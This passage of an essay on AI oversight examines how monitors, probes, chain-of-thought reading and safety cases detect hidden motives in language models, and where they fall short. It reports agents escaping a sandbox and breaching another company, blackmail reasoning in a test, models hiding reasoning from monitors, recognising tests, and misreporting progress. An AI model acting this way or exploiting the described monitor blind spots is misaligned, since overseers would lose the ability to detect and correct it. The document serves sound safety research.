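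Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a case closer to a reward signal. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but descriptions of its states did mention it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, reconstructed states from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's state at one token. This made the model give odd numbers more often than a random change did. The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reliably reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. The reward was also described in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can find a value signal left by training.

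Some local signals may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this as a speculative worry, giving the example of a model with a hidden trigger that it can't describe but other methods can detect. Their verbaliser starts as a copy of the model under study, so it might also be unable to describe the trigger.

Describing every state is also impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, because each description takes about 500 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the states over a stretch of text and describing the average. This helped with signs that the model had invented a fact, which persisted across the invented passage, but weakened the signal for secret words, which was strongest at a single point. Averaging could also hide a brief change in value.

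### What did training change?

An overseer who has a copy of the model from before training can run it and the trained model on the same text, then subtract one model's internal state from the other's. Most information about the text cancels out, leaving whatever training changed, including local signals.

Karvonen and colleagues gave such differences to their activation oracles. They had trained models to give risky financial advice, encourage dangerous sports or give bad medical advice, mixing in ordinary conversations to make the change less obvious. An auditor using the oracle's descriptions averaged 2 out of 5, about the same as with an earlier method. A score of 2 meant identifying the subject of the training, such as risky finance. A higher score required noticing that something was wrong with the model, which may not have been possible because most of the models behaved normally outside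 that subject.

The same comparison works on the J-space. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that after assistant training, reactions such as empathy and safety concerns appeared in that space while Claude was still reading the user's message. But this comparison misses inaccessible states, which subtracting whole states includes.

The subtraction shows what is new or stronger, so it can miss older signals that matter. The value neurons and emotion directions described earlier seem to have existed before reinforcement learning. If training connects an old value signal to a new action, the signal may look the same in both copies, and the difference may appear only in later layers, once the action is already under way. Averaging over prompts can also cancel out opposite changes, as it can in the Jacobian lens.

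### Inferring preferences from choices

Choice tests need no access to the model's internals. The overseer offers pairs of options, records which ones the model picks, and fits a value $u$ to each option:

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

Suppose a purchasing agent chooses supplier A over supplier B 80% of the time when their offers are identical. That is a difference in value of 1.39 on a log-odds scale. If B has to cut its price by 10% before the agent chooses each supplier equally often, the agent's preference for A is worth a 10% discount. The overseer can measure this preference without knowing whether the signal is local, even if the agent can't report it.

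The agent may favour A because training rewarded it for doing so, or because it believes that A delivers on time, and the test doesn't show which. To find out, the overseer could tell the agent that both suppliers have the same delivery record and see whether the preference remains. An agent that recognises the test may also choose differently from how it would at work.

Changing the prompt can also reveal what causes other behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and tests possible causes. In one case, the open model Gemma-3-27B misread the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. After the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts.

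They also tested whether internal methods would help an AI agent predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. Activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders gave no improvement over reading the transcript alone. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but explicitly connected them for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. These methods had helped in auditing games, where the flaws were planted. The difference suggests that results from planted flaws may not carry over to ordinary behaviour, though neither kind of test is quite like searching for an unknown motive.

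| Method | Needs global accessibility? | Needs a hypothesis? | Shows causal use? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | Mostly | No | Only with a swap or ablation | Misses signals that don't consistently favour a word |
| Supervised probe | No | Yes, and labels | No | Learns something that merely accompanies the target |
| Sparse autoencoder | No | No, but someone must recognise the feature | No | The feature is missing or mislabelled |
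| Attribution graph | No | An output to explain | Estimates it for that output | Limited to features already found |
| Activation oracle | Unclear | A question | No | Confident wrong answers |
| Natural-language autoencoder | Unclear | No | Only if an edited description changes behaviour | False details and omitted faint signals |
| Before-and-after comparison | No | No | No | Misses old signals put to new use |
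| Choice test | No | Yes, about which options to compare | Shows that the options matter, not which internal state does | Confuses preferences with beliefs |

### Searching for a local value signal

Several methods in the table could together show that a signal is both local and in use, though none can alone. Suppose an agent has learned to plan deliveries through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the parcel reaches a shop before closing time and 0 otherwise. At each stage, the agent can keep its current route or look for another. Researchers suspect that a local value signal makes the agent persist with some routes and abandon others.

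Overseers can begin with pairs of prompts that have the same subject and wording but different expected rewards. One prompt might say that the drive takes three hours and the shop closes in five, and the other that the drive takes five hours and the shop closes in three. Half the pairs give the closing time first, so a probe can't succeed by using only the order of the numbers. For each prompt, the overseers make the agent keep its route in 50 runs and average the rewards, which might be 0.9 for the first prompt and 0.1 for the second.

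Next, they record the agent's state just before it decides, and fit a simple probe by averaging the differences within $n$ pairs:

$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h_i^{\text{high}} - h_i^{\text{low}}\big)$$

Suppose the state consists of one number for the type of parcel and one for value. A pair about flowers gives (7, 2) and (7, −1), and a pair about books gives (−4, 1) and (−4, −2). Both differences are (0, 3), so the parcel type cancels and $w$ points along the value signal. In a real model, the researchers would repeat this at every layer and choose a layer using pairs they had set aside.

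The probe then has to work on different tasks, such as fixing code or negotiating a price, where the researchers have measured expected reward in the same way. They should compare the probe's predictions with predictions from the text alone, including its length, which did nearly as well as the value neurons in some of the tests by Xu and colleagues.

Even a probe that passes might be measuring whether a plan is feasible instead of how much the agent values it. To separate the two, the researchers could train a second copy of the original model with the reward reversed, so that it earns 1 for arriving after the shop has closed. If the probe gives high readings to on-time routes in both copies, it is measuring feasibility. If it gives high readings to whichever routes earn each copy its reward, it is probably measuring value.

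To find out whether the agent uses the signal, they change it. With $\hat w$ as the probe's direction scaled to length 1, and $m$ as the average reading along it, the two edits are

$$h_{\text{ablated}} = h - (\hat w \cdot h - m)\,\hat w, \qquad h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha\,\hat w$$

Ablation replaces each state's reading along $\hat w$ with the average reading $m$, while steering shifts each state's own reading by $\alpha$. If $\hat w = (0, 1)$ and $m = 0.5$, ablation turns (7, 2) into (7, 0.5), and steering with $\alpha = -3$ turns it into (7, −1). If this direction carries the value signal, raising the reading should make the agent persist with hopeless routes, and lowering it should make the agent abandon good ones. Ablation should make persistence depend less on a route's prospects.

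The researchers repeat both edits with 99 random directions, moving the state by the same distance each time. If direction makes no difference, the probe's direction has a 1 in 100 chance of producing the largest effect. They also check that the edited agent can still write clearly and answer factual questions, since damage to the network can look like a loss of motivation.

Last, the researchers ask the agent about its route. An unedited agent can compare five hours with three and say that the route will fail, so a correct answer doesn't show that it has access to the value signal. The researchers therefore raise the signal on a hopeless route and ask whether the route will work, whether the agent wants to keep it, and how it compares with another route. They record the answers and the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and look for changes in the Jacobian lens readout.

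| Result | What it would suggest | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The probe works on deliveries but not on new tasks | A signal specific to deliveries, or a probe that learned the wording | Whether a more general signal exists |
| The probe works on new tasks, but the edits do no more than random ones | Value information is decodable | Whether the agent uses another copy |
| Every edit damages performance, whichever way the signal moves | General disruption | Whether the direction carries value |
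| Persistence rises and falls with the signal, and so do the answers | A value signal that reports can use | How many other computations can use it |
| Persistence changes, but the answers, probabilities and lens readings don't | A good candidate for a local value signal | Whether other questions or training would make it reportable |

In the last case, the agent would keep driving towards a shop while saying that it would arrive too late. An overseer who trusted the explanation would expect the agent to turn back.

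A failure to find the signal is harder to interpret. Researchers may have probed the wrong token, or the agent may combine several numbers in a way that an average difference can't detect. If ablation changes nothing, a second circuit may carry the same value, as the maze network's spare cheese circuits seemed to. Later layers could also recompute the value from the prompt after researchers remove it from an earlier layer.

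The experiment might be too small to detect an effect. Suppose the agent keeps its route half the time, and the researchers run it 100 times with the edit and 100 times without. Chance would often produce a difference of 10 percentage points, so the two rates would have to differ by about 14 points to stand out. Repeating the test with more runs, other layers and a nonlinear probe would make a null result more convincing. Even then, the null result would only count against a signal for expected delivery reward. The agent could still have a local preference for motorways, which none of these prompts would have tested.

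## What should monitoring rely on?

Searching for the delivery agent's value signal takes a team of researchers who already have a suspicion to investigate. A developer that runs thousands of agents also needs a continuous monitor that works without anyone guessing the motive first. The chain of thought and the workspace are the obvious things to monitor because their contents are in words or close to it. Whether monitoring them is enough depends on how much harmful behaviour passes through them.

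### Why a difficult plan should be readable

An agent that wants to rig a tender has to work out who makes the decision, what they will read, and what to tell anyone who asks. It is unlikely to have practised that exact sequence, so it has to reason through it, and a transformer can do only a limited amount of reasoning before it has to write something down.

Within a forward pass, information only moves up through the layers, so a model with 60 layers can perform at most 60 layers' worth of dependent steps before it produces a token. Attention lets a later position read from an earlier one, but each layer can only read the results of layers below it, so attention doesn't raise this limit. If a plan takes 200 layers' worth of dependent steps, the model has to write intermediate results into tokens at least three times and read them back in at the first layer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*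 (Korbak et al., 2025) argues for monitoring this written reasoning. It distinguishes tasks that a model can't do without reasoning in writing from tasks where the model merely tends to reason that way, and it calls the opportunity for monitoring fragile.

Shorter reasoning can fit inside one forward pass and never appear in the text. But Claude could answer almost no two-hop questions after researchers removed most of its J-space, so even a plan with one hidden inference may have to pass through that workspace. If both halves of the argument hold, the plans that require the most reasoning are the easiest to monitor.

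Anthropic gives an example from the blackmail test described earlier, this time with the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail" as it read about the executive's affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read about its own shutdown. This version never blackmailed the executive, so a monitor that raised an alarm at those words would have correctly detected what the model had noticed but mispredicted what it would do.

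The argument also covers only difficult plans, and many harmful actions are easy. An agent may need only a step or two to edit a failing test or tell a customer what they want to hear. Difficulty also depends on the model, since a stronger model may do in one pass what a weaker one had to write out. An overseer therefore can't assume that a plan that appeared in the old model's text will appear in the new one's.

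The layer limit implies only that intermediate results must go through tokens. A reader may not understand those tokens, and they may not be in the chain of thought, because an agent can also pass information back to its first layer by running a command and reading the result. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* doesn't call J-space monitoring sufficient, because a well-practised behaviour might not need the workspace at all.

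### Models have become better at controlling their reasoning text

OpenAI measures how often a model follows instructions about its own chain of thought, such as reasoning through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". A low score is reassuring for oversight, because a model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning when asked probably can't keep a plan out either.

The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes early tests of more than 13 models, most of which succeeded in controlling their reasoning less than 10% of the time. The models scored higher, between 38% and 69%, on controlling their final answers. GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR" but used it, flagged the mistake in its reasoning, and then used it four more times.

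Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that later models did much better, citing figures from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra (a safety report published with the model).

| Model | Length of the reasoning | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 1.7% |
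| GPT-5.6 Sol | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 60.9% |

The top two rows aren't directly comparable with the rest, because ten thousand characters of English is roughly 2,500 tokens and longer reasoning is harder for models to control. But the last three rows use the same range of lengths, and the rise in control across them is very large. This rise was hard to predict from the earlier tests, in which reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers had reduced control more than tenfold.

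A model may be able to control its chain of thought without using that control to hide anything. OpenAI also tested what Astra did when it knew someone was monitoring its reasoning, and found that it sometimes wrote much less. In some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings, it wrote no chain of thought and only made tool calls. OpenAI describes the overall change as a decline in monitorability.

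Those attacks don't contradict the argument about layers, because each tool call and its result pass through tokens that an overseer can read. However, the overseer would see what the agent did but not why, and might see it too late to prevent anything.

Other results are more encouraging. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Astra completed a simulated attack through a software supplier in 29.2% of runs. Astra often recognised the limits of the task in its reasoning before going beyond them, which would have given a monitor some evidence to read. OpenAI also says that Astra doesn't routinely deceive users. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as Sol. But if the flags depended partly on the model's reasoning, less readable reasoning could also have lowered the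 count.

Chain-of-thought monitoring is therefore still useful, but developers have to measure its reliability again for every model. They could use the lens as a second source when a model writes out little of its reasoning, although the lens would still miss anything outside the workspace.

### How much does a detection rate cover?

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful cases that pass through the workspace and 5% of the rest. If a share $s$ of all cases passes through, the monitor's overall detection rate is

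$$D = 0.9\,s + 0.05\,(1 - s)$$

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the cases that pass through the workspace and 5% of those that don't. If 80% of the cases in a developer's test pass through the workspace, the monitor catches 73% overall (72% + 1%). If only 30% pass through in real use, the same monitor catches 30.5% (27% + 3.5%).

Suppose the monitor misses 95% of local cases, and a probe is added that independently catches half of them. Together they miss 0.95 × 0.5 = 47.5% of local cases and catch the other 52.5%.

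| Share passing through the workspace | Monitor alone | Monitor and probe |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73% | 82.5% |
| 30% | 30.5% | about 64% |
| 0% | 5% | 52.5% |

The probe looks like a modest improvement of less than 10 percentage points on the test cases, but with a 30% share it more than doubles the detection rate. A developer that chose monitors by their benefit on the test cases could easily decide that the probe wasn't worth using.

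A monitor's detection rate in tests will therefore hold in real use only if the same share of cases passes through the workspace, or if the monitor works about equally well on cases that do and cases that don't. The model organisms described earlier suggest that the share is higher in tests, because researchers tend to install flaws that have names and to train models on documents that describe those flaws.

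A model can also behave differently in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. In the blackmail test, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When Anthropic's researchers turned off the patterns associated with being tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did threaten blackmail in some runs. A monitor that found no harmful plan in the original test would have been correct, but its result would have been falsely reassuring about situations the model took to be real.

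### When monitors share a blind spot

The calculation counts a flag from the probe as a detection. In practice, a person or a system has to decide whether the flag is a false alarm, and that decision may depend on the text. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews cases, agents that investigate them, and human responders.

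Suppose the probe flags half of the local cases, but the reviewer reads only the transcript, finds nothing wrong, and dismisses nine in ten of those flags. The probe then adds only 5% of local cases. If 30% of cases pass through the workspace, total detection falls from about 64% to about 34%, close to what the monitor caught alone. To keep the probe's benefit, the reviewer needs a way to investigate a flag when the transcript shows nothing wrong, for example by rerunning the agent with the flagged signal turned down.

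Some of OpenAI's most important activity bypasses the probes. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal use of Codex, its coding agent, go straight to the reviewer because of the probes' sensitivity. The reviewer examines recent conversations, reasoning and tool use, so the text and actions are checked more thoroughly. But unless another check reads the internal states, a local signal would have to affect something the reviewer can see to be detected.

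Where OpenAI uses the probes, it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity they don't flag, to estimate how much harmful activity they miss. If the probes don't flag 100,000 runs, the reviewer sees 5,000 of them. If three of those are harmful, the estimate for the whole set is about 60. Even if the reviewer finds none, there could plausibly be as many as 60, because a sample of 5,000 would miss all 60 about one time in twenty.

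The estimate also depends on what the reviewer can recognise. If it notices only half of the harmful runs it sees, finding three suggests 120 harmful runs rather than 60. If a local signal leads an agent to choose a slightly worse supplier, with a reasonable explanation each time, the reviewer may find nothing, however large the sample. Choice tests would be a better check in that case because they compare decisions across many runs.

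OpenAI has also tested the system on a real incident. In July 2026, its agents escaped a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with its new monitors running. They raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. In September, the system flagged another agent within 15 minutes after it reached the live internet.

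Those results are good evidence that monitors can catch an escape, which involves unusual actions that a monitor can recognise without knowing the motive. They are weaker evidence that monitors would catch an agent that pursues the wrong goal within its permissions. The replay also used an incident that OpenAI already knew about when it improved the monitors, so it doesn't show how well they would detect something new.

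### Should developers train motives to be accessible?

If detection depends heavily on the share of cases that pass through the workspace, developers could try to raise that share. Counterfactual reflection training, described earlier, is the closest thing to a tested method. It made a model's progress reports more honest, but about five sixths of the improvement disappeared when researchers removed ethics-related words from the J-space.

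The dishonesty returned, which suggests that its original cause was still there. Training seems to have given the model an accessible reason to be honest, which usually outweighed whatever made it misreport its work. The researchers didn't identify the original cause or test whether it had become easier to read.

An overseer who saw "honest" and "integrity" in the J-space would know that the model was taking honesty into account, but not whether a local signal was pushing it toward dishonesty. If later training strengthened such a signal, the model might become less honest while the same words still appeared.

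The delivery agent could provide a more direct test. Suppose researchers have found a local signal that makes it persist with hopeless routes. They could train the agent to reflect on its route choices, then raise the signal artificially and ask again why it is keeping the route. If it now reported a pull towards the route, and the reported strength rose and fell with the signal, the training would have made the signal accessible. If it kept driving and gave a sensible explanation based on closing times, the training would have changed the agent's explanations without giving it access to the cause.

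Another approach is to train a model to report its preferences accurately, as Plunkett and colleagues did. Developers can then check the reports against the model's later choices instead of judging how convincing its explanations sound. But even accurate reports may not come from the state that guides those choices.

Training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide what the monitor reads. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning recommend hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that rewards don't encourage the model to evade monitoring.

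Reflection training changes what the model tends to say, which is what the lens measures, even though it doesn't reward the model for particular lens readings. A reassuring reading is therefore weaker evidence after the training, because developers have taught the model to produce the words they hope to see. A sensible check would use a method that played no part in the training, such as a choice test or a probe for a quantity that the reflections never mention.

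Developers have some reason to make motives more accessible, especially for decisions they can check in other ways. But they shouldn't treat the training itself as proof that it worked. They would need to show that harmful cases had moved into the workspace, rather than that the workspace contained more agreeable words.

### What a safety argument should say about coverage

Developers have begun to write down why they think a model is safe to train or use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people.

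OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, extends the idea to training. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November the company had put some version of this into practice. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now link to an approved safety case.

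A safety case that relies on monitoring has to specify which harmful cases the monitors would catch and how often. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. This is useful to measure, but a high score wouldn't show that monitors could detect a motive that hadn't yet affected the model's reasoning or actions.

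A developer could make the claim more informative by reporting results separately for accessible and local cases. Suppose a model organism misbehaves in 400 test runs. Removing the plan from the J-space stops the misbehaviour in 300 of them but not in the other 100. The monitor catches 270 of the 300 and 5 of the 100. A safety case that gave only the total, 275 out of 400 or 69%, would not show that the monitor misses 95% of the local cases.

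With the separate results, a reader who doubts that three quarters of real cases pass through the workspace can recalculate with a different share. The reader can also see that the evidence is thin, since five detections in 100 runs are consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 11%. The sorting is imperfect, because some of the 100 plans may be in the workspace in a form the lens can't read, but it is better than assuming that the test cases resemble real ones.

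A coverage claim should also specify the model version and test conditions. Astra's control over its chain of thought shows how quickly a measurement can become outdated, and a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI's guidelines recommend that developers track how often models recognise tests and set a rate at which training must stop. The claim could then include how detection changed when the model showed no sign of recognising the test.

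It also needs to specify where the monitors run. The September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's later use inside or outside the company. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. That much extra computing will tempt developers to leave some activity unmonitored, and a detection rate measured on monitored runs doesn't apply to that activity.

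Outside assessors may test some of these claims. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give four organisations access to its internal models and systems. Among them, Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training, and Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess, including that "reasoning behind subversion would be detectable".

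Even if that claim is true, it could leave a gap, because a well-practised form of subversion might involve very little reasoning. Apollo partly covers this gap with its other claims, which are that training didn't encourage subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, and that models haven't attempted it during internal use. The claim about training may matter most for local signals, because assessors can examine which behaviours were rewarded without first finding what those rewards produced inside the model.

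When a developer can't defend any estimate of the share that passes through the workspace, it has to assume the worst case. With the invented numbers, a monitor that relies on accessible states would then catch only 5%. The safety case would have to rest mainly on measures that work whatever the agent wants, such as restricting what it can reach. OpenAI already does some of this by training its frontier models without live internet access. Its system for stopping research jobs, which Raj describes, can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, but something must first prompt that decision.

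A developer could also wait to build a more capable model until it can monitor one. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* predicts that the main methods for auditing alignment will get worse as models improve. It proposes that companies agree on capability limits and not cross them until monitoring reaches a specific milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Such a milestone would cover local signals only if companies tested the successor on cases where the model's reasoning contains no trace of the motive.
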